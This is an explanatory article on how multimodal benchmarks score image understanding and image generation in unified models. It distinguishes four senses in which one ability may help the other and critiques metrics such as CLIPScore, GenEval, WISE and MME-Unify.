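# How multimodal benchmarks test understanding, generation, and transfer between the two

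## Unified models and four meanings of "one ability helps the other"

A unified multimodal model is an AI system that can both answer questions about images and make images. Until recently, two different kinds of program did these jobs. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models that read images grew out of language models, while image generators came to rely on a separate technique, diffusion. Interest in combining the two spread widely after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

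In this field, understanding means taking in images, usually with some text, and answering in text. For example, someone might photograph a departure board and ask which platform the next train to Leeds leaves from. Generation means producing or editing an image from text, images or both, as when someone asks for a picture of a fox asleep in a rowing boat. A model that takes in images but outputs only text is called a vision-language model.

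Some tasks call for both abilities. A pupil who has to find an angle in a geometry diagram often draws a helper line first, joining two points or extending a side, to reveal a pair of matching triangles. A unified model could in principle do the same by reading the diagram, adding the line, and using the new diagram to find the answer.

Much of the interest in unified models rests on the hope that understanding and generation improve each other. Such an improvement is generally called cross-capability transfer, though benchmark authors often call it synergy. Shi, Dong and colleagues (2025) ask in the subtitle of *RealUnify* whether unified models truly benefit from unification. The answer depends on the meaning of "benefit", a word researchers use in at least four ways.

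### How the systems work

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that when given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the passage.

Diffusion works on a whole image at once. Training adds random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict it. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Flow matching is a closely related method in which the network learns the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change to become a clean one.

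An encoder lets a language model handle images by cutting them into patches and turning the patches into image tokens. Some encoders give each patch a list of numbers that captures mainly what the patch shows. Others replace each patch with an entry from a fixed codebook. A decoder can rebuild the pixels from these entries, so a model can generate an image token by token, much as it writes a sentence.

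### Three ways to build one

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts unified systems into three types. The first is a single model trained on understanding and generation together, with parameters that serve both. One example is BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance described in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). BAGEL predicts text token by token and generates images by a form of flow matching. One set of parameters processes text and input images, and a second set processes the images it generates, but each stream can use information from the other at every layer.

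The second type joins modules that developers trained separately. Typically, a vision-language model reads the request and passes a summary of it, encoded as internal numbers, to a diffusion model that generates the image. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) lists UniWorld-V1, OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image among the systems of this type. Deng and colleagues grant that models built this way learn quickly from little data, but they object that the summary is small, so much of what the first module computed may never reach the second.

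In the third type, a language model writes a prompt and sends it to an image tool, which can be another company's product. The two models share only an interface.

Not everyone would call all three types unified. In *Janus*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that passes image generation to an external diffusion model as using a tool, since it cannot produce an image itself. Wen and colleagues accept the wider use of "unified" but analyse tool-calling systems separately. The first two types are also hard to separate. Wen and colleagues' text describes UniPic2 as jointly trained and OneCAT as a set of separate modules, but their table of models reverses these labels.

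Models of the first type differ in how much their two abilities share. In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which parameters each ability uses and found that the two abilities share 50% of the main network in BAGEL and 87% in Janus-Pro, a successor to Janus. When they taught each model a new object through one ability and tested the other, more carried over in BAGEL. This shows that more sharing does not guarantee more transfer, though a comparison of two models that also differ in size cannot establish a trend.

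### Why the abilities might help each other, or get in the way

There are three usual reasons to expect one ability to help the other. One is that both need some of the same information. A model has to register depth and outline to say which of two cups is in front, and it needs the same information to draw them correctly. Training it to draw might therefore improve the internal representations it uses to answer questions.

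Knowledge can also guide drawing. Deng and colleagues give BAGEL a photograph of a statue and ask it to place the statue among the national flower of the country that invented sushi. The model first reasons in text that the flower is cherry blossom, then edits the picture. A generator that had learned only how captions match pictures would have little information for identifying the flower.

The last reason is that a drawing can serve as a scratchpad, as with the helper line. Some intermediate results, such as the state of a sliding puzzle after four moves, are easier to show in a picture than to describe in words.

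However, the two abilities can also compete for parameters, because a model has a limited number of them and training for one task may push them to values that suit the other less well. Deng and colleagues tested this on a small language model, keeping the data and training settings the same and changing only how much of the model the two abilities shared. The version with a complete second set of parameters for drawing did best, most clearly on generation. They took this as a sign that the two objectives lead training towards different solutions. But that version also had about twice as many parameters as the fully shared one, so part of its advantage may come from its size.

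How much the tasks compete seems to depend on how hard they are. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, trained models on text and image generation together. When the images were plain coloured backgrounds, the models predicted text better than a model trained on text alone. When the images were natural photographs, they predicted it slightly worse. This comparison measured skill with text, not images, but the same limit on capacity applies.

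Image encoding is the other source of trouble. To answer a question about a photograph, a model mostly needs information about what the photograph shows, but to generate an image it needs texture, edges and exact position. Wu, Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single encoder has to compromise between these needs, and they gave Janus two encoders. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary of the Janus experiments, adding generation lowered the average score on four understanding tests by 4.4 points when both abilities used one encoder, and had almost no effect when each had its own. This suggests that sharing an encoder, more than learning to generate images, caused the loss.

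Many developers have since moved the same way. *What Generation Knows* (2026) describes a shift from fully shared designs to specialised visual pathways. It adds that combining understanding and generation in one architecture has not yet produced effective synergy between them.

### Four things that "helps" can mean

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish structural from functional unification in *Beyond Structural Unification*. A model is structurally unified if it offers several abilities through shared parts. It is functionally unified only if it does better overall than suitable reference models, without a meaningful loss in any ability that matters. Inspecting how a model is built is enough to check structural unification, but checking functional unification requires a comparison. Three of the four meanings below are such comparisons, each with a different reference. The scores are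 invented unless a source is named.

**Training gain** is a model's score on one ability after training on both, minus its score after training on that ability alone, other things equal. Suppose we train one copy of a model on understanding alone and another on both understanding and generation, then give them the same questions about images. If the first scores 60 and the second 63, the training gain for understanding is 3 points. The gain for generation is calculated separately. If a copy trained only on generation scores 70 on a drawing test and the jointly trained copy scores 68, the training gain for generation is −2 points.

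Keeping other things equal is difficult. The joint copy has been trained on extra pictures, and it might have gained just as much by learning to understand them as by learning to generate them. Qiu and colleagues raise this objection against joint-training studies in general, since a gain may come from the data and not from the architecture where the data for the two tasks overlap. The source of the gain matters for the case for unification, because a vision-language model could have been trained on the same pictures, but a developer who only wants a better score can ignore it.

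The size of a training gain also depends on how much the model has already learned. In one set of earlier experiments that Qiu and colleagues cite, the benefit of adding generation shrank from 5.0 points with 1 million understanding examples to 0.4 with 7 million.

Matched copies are expensive to train, so benchmark authors usually have to work with finished models. Wen and colleagues, for example, take a unified model's score and subtract that of the vision-language model it was built from, or of the nearest available stand-in. The difference approximates a training gain, but the two models usually differ in more than image-generation training.

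**Inference gain** is a model's score when it uses its other ability as an intermediate step, minus its score without that step. Both scores use the same parameters. If the joint copy scores 63 when it answers directly and 58 when it first draws a helper line, its inference gain is −5.

Dong, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generation and Accuracy*, ran this comparison on 600 geometry problems that require helper lines. SenseNova-U1-8B, a unified model, solved 43.8% of them from the original diagram and 37.3% when it drew its own lines, an inference gain of −6.5 points. Given a correct drawing, it solved 50.8%. So a good drawing was worth having, and the model could not reliably produce one. (The correct drawing also gives away which line to add, which is often the hard part of such a problem, so not all of the 7 points need come from seeing the line.)

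Dong and colleagues then trained the model further on reading diagrams, editing them and solving problems with them. The new version scored 25.3 points higher than the old one when both made their own drawings. This improvement is large, but it is not an inference gain because both versions used the same procedure.

**System gain** is a unified model's score minus the score of a matched pipeline of two separate models. For the request about the statue and the flowers, the first model in the pipeline works out that the flower is cherry blossom and writes an instruction, and the second edits the photograph. If the unified model scores 66 on a set of such requests and the pipeline scores 62, the system gain is 4 points.

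The models must be matched because, if the pipeline consists of older or weaker models, the 4-point difference may only reflect that. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting every model from the same checkpoint (a saved state of one model) and deriving all the task-specific training data from the same examples.

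**Agreement** is whether a model shows the same knowledge when it answers questions and when it draws. For example, a benchmark could test 100 facts, such as the number of legs on a spider, each both as a question and as a request for a picture. If the model gets 55 right both ways and 15 wrong both ways, agreement is 70 out of 100.

This agreement is not a gain, since there is no second model or procedure to compare with. If a model got every fact wrong in both its answers and its drawings, the two would still agree on all 100. Agreement also can't be calculated from the two separate scores. If a model answers 80 of the facts correctly and draws 60 correctly, its answers and drawings could agree on as few as 40 or as many as 80, depending on whether the mistakes fall on the same facts. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark that measures this kind of consistency, also reports that strong understanding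 or generation does not guarantee it.

### One without the others

One ability can help the other in some of these four senses and not in others, in almost any combination. The hypothetical joint copy above has a training gain of 3 points in understanding and an inference gain of −5. Learning to draw may have improved its ability to recognize shapes, while its drawings remained too inaccurate to reason from.

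The reverse is also possible, even without a jointly trained model. Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with a separate image model, GPT-image2, that drew for it. The pair solved 71.6% of the problems with its own helper lines and 69.8% without them. The difference is about eleven problems in 600 and could be chance. Even a large and certain gain of this kind would show only that drawings help, and would be no evidence for training the two abilities together. A second pair, Qwen3-VL-8B with an image-editing model, scored 7 points lower when it drew.

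A system gain can also appear when neither ability has improved on its own. The unified model may do better only because it doesn't have to put all the information it extracted from the photograph into a written instruction. And two modules that never trained together may agree on nearly every fact about spiders because each learned from its own large collection of pictures and captions.

An ordinary benchmark result doesn't show whether one ability helps the other in any of these four senses. If a unified model scores 80 on questions about photographs and 75 on drawing, it evidently has both abilities, but without any training in drawing the 80 might have been 83 or 74. A reader can tell which of the four senses a benchmark score bears on by looking at what the score is compared with.

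## How separate tests score answers and images

Researchers usually test a unified model's understanding and generation separately. *Unison* lists MMBench and MMMU among the tests of understanding, and GenEval and DPG-Bench among the tests of generation. An understanding test compares a model's answers with an answer key, and a generation test compares its images with the prompts. Researchers calculate gains by subtracting one such score from another, so flaws in the scores also affect the gains.

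### From an image question to a percentage

*MMBench* (2023) has over 3,000 multiple-choice questions about images, sorted into 20 categories by the ability they test. Some questions test whether a model can read text in a picture, and others test whether it can locate an object or draw a simple inference. The model receives an image, a question and the options, and writes a reply. Since many models reply with a sentence instead of a letter, a program searches the reply for the chosen option, and a language model helps interpret unclear replies. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

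Guessing inflates such a percentage. On questions with four options, a model that can answer 60 out of 100 and guesses the rest will score about 70. MMBench counters this with CircularEval, which asks each question several times while rotating the options through the letters A to D. The model gets the point only if it answers correctly every time. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 256 chance of passing a four-option question, and one that always picks A never passes.

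*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, reports that CircularEval typically lowers scores by 10–20% and attributes the drop to models' sensitivity to superficial cues such as the order of the options. The survey also gives MMBench scores of 84.8% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so MMBench has little room left to show improvement. If a model already scores 85%, learning to generate images can add at most 15 points.

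*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test of 11,500 college-level problems from 30 subjects, most of them multiple choice. Models usually answer each question once, so lucky guesses count. Random guessing scores 22.1% on the validation set, the part researchers most often report.

### Questions that need no image

A test of this kind measures understanding only if the model has to use the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, checked this by giving 22 language models only the text of questions from six well-known benchmarks, including MMBench and MMMU. Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU without the images, almost twice the chance level. The related model Gemini Pro Vision scored 44.4% with them.

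Some of the questions contain their own answer, such as one that asks for the shape of a "round dirt circle". Others only require general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. A third group requires the image, but the model may have been trained on the question and its answer.

To separate these effects, the study defines two measures. What it calls multi-modal gain is a model's score with images minus the same model's score without them:

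MG = S(with images) − S(without images)

Multi-modal leakage is the amount by which a vision-language model without images beats the language model it was built from, or zero if it does not:

ML = max(0, S(without images) − S(language model))

Multi-modal gain is how much a model's score rises when it can see the images. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, scored 53.6% on MMMU with images and 45.1% without, a gain of 8.5 points. On MMBench it scored 69.6% and 17.6%, a gain of 52 points, so its score depended on the images far more there than on MMMU. The term could be misread as referring to image generation, but even a model that can't generate images can have a multi-modal gain.

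The study's most striking case of leakage is Sphinx-X-MoE, a vision-language model that scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than the language model it was built on. With images it scored only 44.8%. The study concludes that test questions had leaked into the training data, but some of the difference probably comes from learning how to answer. The same language model rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, which leaves 8.5 points unexplained.

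Better vision or image generation can't improve a model's score on questions it already answers correctly from the text alone, such as naming the capital of Nebraska. Suppose that learning to draw raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60% on questions that do need the image. Its score would rise 10 points on a test made up entirely of such questions. If the model could answer 40% of the test from the text alone, its score would rise only 6 points, which is easier to mistake for noise.

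Leakage can cause the opposite error. A model trained on both understanding and generation has usually seen more pictures and captions than one trained on understanding alone. If some of them overlap with the test, the model's score rises even though neither ability has helped the other. Researchers can easily check for this by rerunning both models without the images, since any remaining difference cannot come from better vision.

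MMStar is the study's attempt at a cleaner test. The researchers gave eight language models all 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and discarded every question that more than two models got right, which left 11,607. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these, looking for questions that require the image. On this set, the 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, and GPT-4V scored 57.1% with images. Random guessing would score 24.6%.

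The low scores without images are less impressive than they look. Eight of the 22 models were used to filter the questions, so their low scores were partly guaranteed. Scores well below chance probably mean that models refused to answer questions about a missing picture. All of the models also date from 2024 or earlier. Current language models have broader knowledge and may well answer some of the 1,500 questions that the older ones could not.

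### Early scores for generated images

A generated image can't be checked against a single correct answer, because many different pictures would satisfy a request for a fox asleep in a rowing boat. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, without using the requests. An image-recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, and FID calculates a single distance from the average and spread of the lists in each collection. A smaller distance means that the generated images resemble the real ones more closely.

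FID measures only realism. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, object that it ignores the prompt. A model could draw dogs when prompted for cats and cats when prompted for dogs, and its FID might not change.

*CLIPScore* (2021) brought the text back in. The metric relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. It began as a way of judging captions for a given image, and researchers later used it to judge images for a given prompt. If c is the list for the text and v the list for the image, then:

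CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so the score runs from 0 to 2.5. The score is hard to interpret because 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art, as *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes. A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with the picture. CLIP treats a sentence much like a bag of words, as *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it may barely distinguish a blue motorcycle beside a red bench from a red motorcycle beside a blue bench.

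### Checking objects with a detector

GenEval scores images with specific checks instead of an overall impression. Each of its 553 prompts follows one of six templates: one object, two objects, a given number of the same object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, or two objects in different colours. The objects come from the 80 everyday classes that a standard object detector can recognise, and counts go no higher than four.

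The prompt "a photo of a blue motorcycle and a red bench" fits the last template. The test takes this prompt and a generated image. The detector draws a box and an outline around each object it recognises with a confidence of at least 0.3. If it doesn't find both a motorcycle and a bench, the image scores 0. Otherwise, the program cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to find the best match among captions that differ only in colour. The image scores 1 if CLIP matches the motorcycle to blue and the bench to red, and 0 otherwise.

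For templates that specify a number of objects, the program counts the boxes, with the confidence threshold raised to 0.9 because the detector tends to find too many copies of an object. For templates that specify positions, it compares the centres of the boxes. The final score is the mean of the six templates' average scores.

Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human judgements of 1,200 images. GenEval matched a person's judgement 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore matched 80% of the time, even though they tuned its pass mark separately for each template, and it did much worse on counting. GenEval's errors came from overlapping objects, clip art, and objects with holes through which the background shows. Its scores have since drifted from human judgement, a problem that a successor, GenEval 2, is meant to fix.

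In 2023, the best model drew 61% of the images correctly overall, but no model got above 15% on positions or 35% on pairs of colours. By March 2026, *RAISE* (2026) reported an overall score of 0.94 and a perfect score on two objects.

RAISE is a procedure for using an existing image model without further training. It works out what the prompt requires, checks each attempt with a vision-language model and other tools, and revises until the requirements are met. Reading images can therefore raise a GenEval score a good deal, but the model that reads the images and the one that generates them may be separate and never have trained together. GenEval can also hardly measure any further benefit from understanding, because the score is only 0.06 below the maximum.

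### Asking questions about the picture

An object detector can only detect objects on its list. Cho and colleagues use the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors", but the detector in GenEval can't detect doors or chipped paint. Question-based scoring avoids the need for a fixed list by having a language model turn the prompt into questions. A model that can read images then answers them about the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match what the prompt requires.

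In early versions, the answering model could give contradictory answers, such as "no" when asked whether the picture contained a motorcycle and then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle was blue. Some questions covered two facts at once, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle was missing or that it was the wrong color. Other questions asked about the same fact twice.

The Davidsonian Scene Graph remedies these faults. A language model first breaks the prompt into the smallest facts a viewer could check, each about an object, a property, a relation between objects, or the image as a whole. It then turns each fact into a yes/no question and records which questions depend on which. If the answer to a question is no, the scorer skips every question that depends on it.

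The prompt about the motorcycle and the bench gives four questions. Is there a motorcycle? Is the motorcycle blue? Is there a bench? Is the bench red? The second question depends on the first, and the fourth depends on the third. The table shows how four possible pictures would score if each check worked perfectly and a skipped question counted as failed.

| Picture | GenEval | Question graph |
|---|---|---|
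| Blue motorcycle, red bench | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Blue motorcycle, green bench | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Red motorcycle, blue bench | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Blue motorcycle, no bench | 0 | 2 of 4 |

Without the dependency rule, the answering model might label the missing bench red, and the last picture would then score 3 of 4. The table also shows why a gain on one scale may not appear on the other. If a model improves from producing the third kind of picture to producing the second, its question-graph score rises by 25 points but its GenEval score stays the same.

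In a check on 30 prompts, 92.2% of the generated questions matched a fact that human annotators had listed, and the questions covered every listed fact. The model that answers the questions is less reliable. Cho and colleagues found that the best answering models available in 2023 handled some kinds of question well but failed on others. A generation score therefore depends partly on how well the answering model understands images.

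*ELLA* (2024) introduced DPG-Bench, which applies the same principles to long prompts. GPT-4 expanded existing descriptions into dense paragraphs that specify the objects in a scene, their properties and their relationships. The model under test generates four images for each prompt. Each prompt's score is the average over its questions, and the final score is the average over all prompts.

A prompt written as a dense paragraph can be difficult to draw, but like the prompts in GenEval, it states everything that should appear in the image. The model needs to follow the instructions and hardly needs to know or infer anything beyond them.

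### Prompts that call for knowledge or reasoning

WISE gives clues instead. One of its prompts asks for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, and the model has to draw a violin. Of its 1,000 prompts, 400 concern culture, 300 time and space, and 300 biology, physics and chemistry. For each one the judge, GPT-4o, receives the prompt, an explanation of what the picture should show, and the generated image. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, and a formula combines them into a WiScore between 0 and 1:

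WiScore = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality) / 2

A correct violin in a picture of middling realism and beauty would get (1.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.85. A picture of a piano with full marks for realism and beauty would get (0 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.30. A model could therefore score 0.30 without getting any prompts right. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-only model, scored 0.32 overall, and some of that could be credit for attractive pictures of the wrong thing.

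Niu and colleagues tested 20 models. The ten image-only models scored between 0.32 and 0.50. BAGEL scored 0.52 when it generated images directly and 0.70 when it first reasoned in text, the best result in the main comparison. Janus-Pro-7B, also a unified model, scored only 0.35. In a supplementary test of newer models, DeepGen 1.0 scored highest, at 0.73. Scores are comparable only when the judge is the same. Qwen-Image falls from 0.62 to 0.50 when a Gemini model is the judge, although the ranking of the models hardly changes.

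*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) contains 900 prompts of four kinds. Some use idioms, such as breaking the ice at a meeting, where a literal drawing would be wrong. Some ask for a poster or infographic and leave the design to the model. The rest describe a person, place or object without naming it, or set up a scene that obeys a scientific law.

Sun and colleagues needed several attempts to write the scientific prompts. A request for a rubber duck and a metal ball in a water tank, meant to test whether a model knows that rubber ducks float, also allows a picture of a cramped tank with the ball resting on top of the duck. They therefore specified a large tank, separate positions and still water. Without such detail, a scorer can mistake an unexpected reading of the prompt for ignorance of physics.

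T2I-ReasonBench uses a language model to write questions and marking criteria for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses these to score the image. The language model is given the intended meaning of most prompts. Correct reasoning accounts for 90% of the score on idioms and 70% on other prompts. Of the 16 models tested, Google's Nano-Banana scored highest with 90.3 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 with 87.8. Qwen-Image was the best open model with 67.8, and BAGEL scored 57.6 with written reasoning.

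*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces T2I-CoReBench, the third and largest of these tests. It has 1,080 prompts and 13,536 yes/no questions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash answers from the generated images. Four of its twelve categories test composition, meaning whether everything the prompt mentions appears as described, often with about 20 elements in one scene. The other eight test reasoning. For example, if the prompt says a fist squeezes a ripe tomato, the image should show the juice. The correct answer to every question is yes, so a judge that tends to answer yes would raise every model's score.

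Among the 38 models, Nano Banana Pro came first with 85.0 overall, scoring 89.7 on composition and 82.7 on reasoning. The best open model, FLUX.2-dev, scored nearly as well on composition (84.7) but only 54.2 on reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is now the main bottleneck for image models. *R2I-Bench* (2025) is a similar benchmark, with 3,068 prompts and its own questions for each. It argues that CLIPScore and WiScore either measure little more than how well an image matches its prompt or do not carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

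### Where the knowledge comes from

A picture of a violin shows that the link between Einstein and violins reached the image, but that knowledge need not have come from the model's ability to answer questions about images. It could have come from the text encoder, the part of every text-to-image model that converts the prompt into numbers for the image generator. In some recent systems, the encoder is a complete language model. An image service may also rewrite the prompt to mention a violin before generating the image. Or the training data may have included many captioned photographs of Einstein with his violin, so the model only had to reproduce a familiar association.

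Image-only models, which Shi and colleagues also include in RealUnify, can score fairly well by these other routes. FLUX.1-dev cannot answer a question about a photograph, yet it scored 0.50 on WISE, close to the 0.52 that BAGEL scored without written reasoning.

All three studies also tested what happens when another model rewrites the prompt to say plainly what the picture should contain. The table gives some of the results, including only the reasoning categories for T2I-CoReBench.

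| Test | Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE (0–1) | FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| | BAGEL | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| | Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| T2I-ReasonBench (0–100) | FLUX.1-dev | 57.1 | 76.9 |
| | Qwen-Image | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| | Nano-Banana | 90.3 | 89.9 |
| T2I-CoReBench (0–100) | Qwen-Image | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| | GPT-Image | 69.0 | 79.9 |
| | Nano Banana | 73.6 | 78.2 |

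FLUX.1-dev scores higher on WISE with a rewritten prompt than BAGEL does with its own reasoning. This comparison favors FLUX.1-dev because GPT-4o, which rewrote the WISE prompts, was given an explanation containing the expected answer. In the other two tests, the rewriter had to work out the answer itself, and the open models still improved by at least 12 points. A language model that rewrites prompts for an image model can therefore supply much of what these tests require.

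The strongest models gain less from rewriting, and Nano-Banana gains nothing on T2I-ReasonBench. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that unified models have an inherent advantage in reasoning. But Sun and colleagues observed that Nano-Banana writes out its reasoning before it draws, so a second rewrite may have little to add. Nano-Banana and GPT-Image are also commercial products that differ from the open models in size, data and much else, so their lead doesn't isolate the effect of unification.

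BAGEL allows a better comparison because the same model can generate images with or without written reasoning. On WISE, reasoning raises the score by 0.18, which is an inference gain for generation. On T2I-CoReBench, it raises scores in the reasoning categories by 7.8 points but lowers composition scores by 6.8, apparently because the reasoning omits some of what the prompt explicitly asked for. However, BAGEL is not given any images to interpret in these tasks, so the gains come from its knowledge of language and facts, which it could have without having learned to interpret images.

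Rewriting prompts does not always help. Niu and colleagues found that 60.1% of the WISE prompts that were difficult for most models remained difficult after rewriting, and in physics the figure was 85.1%. Li and colleagues describe a model that failed to draw a car with square wheels even when the rewritten prompt explicitly asked for them, presumably because nearly every car in its training images had round ones.

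Sun and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge is lost when a model generates an image. They had each model's text component describe the intended image. They then scored the description by the same criteria as the image, leaving out image quality, for a maximum of 90 points. On prompts about unnamed people, places and objects, BAGEL scored 67.6 for its descriptions and 47.8 for its images. On posters and infographics, the scores were 84.4 and 43.2. Nano-Banana's two scores were never more than 5 points apart.

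They interpret the difference as a failure to transfer understanding into the image, but it also includes ordinary drawing problems. For example, a poster needs legible lettering, which is much easier to describe than to draw, and BAGEL draws lettering poorly. Two separate averages also don't measure how well BAGEL's descriptions match its drawings.

Comparing whole groups of models is no more conclusive. In WISE, Niu and colleagues report that unified models that combine a language model with diffusion outperform image-only models. Sun and colleagues find that most unified models score well below diffusion models, while Li and colleagues find diffusion models slightly ahead on average. The results differ partly because the papers classify models differently. Qwen-Image, which is among the strongest open systems in all three tests, counts as unified in WISE and as a diffusion model in the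 other two.

None of the three tests can measure how much learning to answer questions about images improves a model's image generation, because none includes a matched model that never learned to answer them. For example, BAGEL scores 0.52 on WISE, but WISE has no score for a version of BAGEL trained only to generate images.

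## Tests that combine both abilities in one score

Many requests call for both words and pictures. Someone who asks how to draw a cartoon cat needs a picture of each step and a sentence that matches it. Since 2025, several research groups have built benchmarks from tasks like this, and they usually combine the results into one score per model.

One argument for these benchmarks is that unified models are built for such tasks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MME-Unify* that developers had mostly demonstrated these abilities with a few selected examples, such as a model adding a helper line to a geometry diagram. Combined tasks can also reveal failures that separate tests miss. MIO-Instruct, an open model, had the highest generation score of the 12 unified models in the paper's first round of tests and the fourth-highest understanding score. But on riddles that require a model to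 choose the answer and draw it, MIO-Instruct chose correctly about 77% of the time and never drew the correct answer.

Testing both abilities also guards against one-sided progress, since a developer who checks only one benchmark could easily miss losses on another. Luo and colleagues cite a case in which further training raised BAGEL's MMMU score from 51.9% to 52.6% but lowered its score on MM-Vet, another test of understanding, from 65.9 to 61.2. The same kind of training lowered the DPG-Bench score of TokenFlow, another unified model, from 71.3 to 22.2.

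These are good reasons to test the abilities together, but a combined score measures transfer only if there is something to compare it with.

### An answer and a drawing for the same problem

MME-Unify has 4,104 items in three domains. The understanding domain has 1,964 multiple-choice questions about single images, sets of images and videos. The generation domain has 1,594 items in six tasks, three of which call for images and three for videos. Xie and colleagues drew the items in these two domains from 12 existing sources, including MMBench, the photo collection COCO and the editing dataset Emu-Edit.

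The third domain consists of 546 items in five mixed tasks, each of which requires both text and images.

| Task | Items | Text part | Image part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles | 100 | Choose the answer, such as "panda" for China's national treasure | Draw it |
| Editing and explaining | 200 | Explain what the instruction asks for | Edit the picture |
| Spot the difference | 104 | Choose the number of differences | Draw the differing regions on a white background |
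| Helper lines | 52 | Choose the answer to a geometry problem | Add the lines to the diagram |
| Mazes | 90 | Choose each move and the resulting position | Draw the maze after each move |

To score the drawings, Xie and colleagues prepared one correct image and several incorrect ones for each item. The model draws its own picture without seeing these images. CLIP then measures how similar that picture is to each prepared image, and the most similar one counts as the model's choice.

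For all tasks except the mazes, the benchmark then calculates two figures:

accuracy = (share of text answers correct + share of images correct) / 2

accuracy-plus = share of items with both the text answer and the image correct

On the riddles, MIO-Instruct got 77% of the text answers right but none of the images, so its accuracy is 38.5% and its accuracy-plus is 0%. The mazes use a stricter version of accuracy-plus that requires every move, position and picture on the route to be correct. No model in the first version completed a maze.

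The overall score uses accuracy, so a model can earn credit on a mixed task without completing one. It can also earn credit by luck, because with four image options, an unrelated picture would be closest to the correct one about a quarter of the time. On editing and explaining, the five open models that could attempt the task got 17% to 24% of the text answers and 20% to 28% of the images right, which is about what guessing would give.

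Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a picture in the wrong style can still count as correct if it is more similar to the correct image than to the other options. The problem is probably worst for geometry, where the options are versions of one diagram with different lines added, and CLIP is poorly suited to telling them apart.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 unified models for the ICLR conference version of MME-Unify, up from 12 in the April 2025 version, so the two versions rank different sets of models. According to a summary on the site Paper Notes, Google's Nano-Banana came first in the newer version with 50.0 out of 100 overall. It scored 69.9 on understanding, 34.1 on generation and 47.0 on the mixed tasks. These average 50.3, so one of the figures must be slightly off. BAGEL scored 40.4 overall and 35.8 on the mixed tasks.

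A model that can't make videos gets zero on half of the generation tasks, so its generation score can't exceed 50. Nano-Banana's low generation score is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its images. The same rule explains why MIO-Instruct leads in generation. It averaged 50.4 on the three image tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could not make videos, averaged 59.6. The overall score thus depends on both how well a model does its tasks and how many kinds of task it can attempt.

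The summary also describes a check in which models picked the correct image from the options instead of drawing one. They scored higher, which is consistent with part of the difficulty being in drawing the image rather than working out what to draw.

The helper-line task comes closest to testing whether drawing improves understanding. In the first version, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 31 of the 52 geometry problems correctly (59.6%), drew the right lines for 18 (34.6%), and did both for 16 (30.8%). It therefore solved 16 of the 18 problems for which it drew the right lines, but only 15 of the other 34.

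The correct lines may have helped Gemini solve the problems, but the same pattern would appear if some problems were easier both to draw and to solve. To separate these explanations, researchers would need Gemini's answers to the same 52 problems without any drawing. Dong and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but MME-Unify does not include one, so its scores do not measure inference gain.

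### Requests for words and pictures

The tasks in MME-Unify are closer to puzzles than to everyday requests. *UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 questions that people might plausibly ask and that need both text and images in the answer. Four of its eight task types have a definite answer and cover landmarks, school science, well-known research papers, and diagrams of technical methods. The other four ask for step-by-step guides to drawing, everyday skills, technology, and exercise.

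One question requires a model to explain why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty and to generate a realistic image with the explanation. The image has to show that visitors stand inside the crown, so even an attractive picture of the whole statue would be wrong. That picture might still get full marks on an ordinary image-generation test because it contains the Statue of Liberty.

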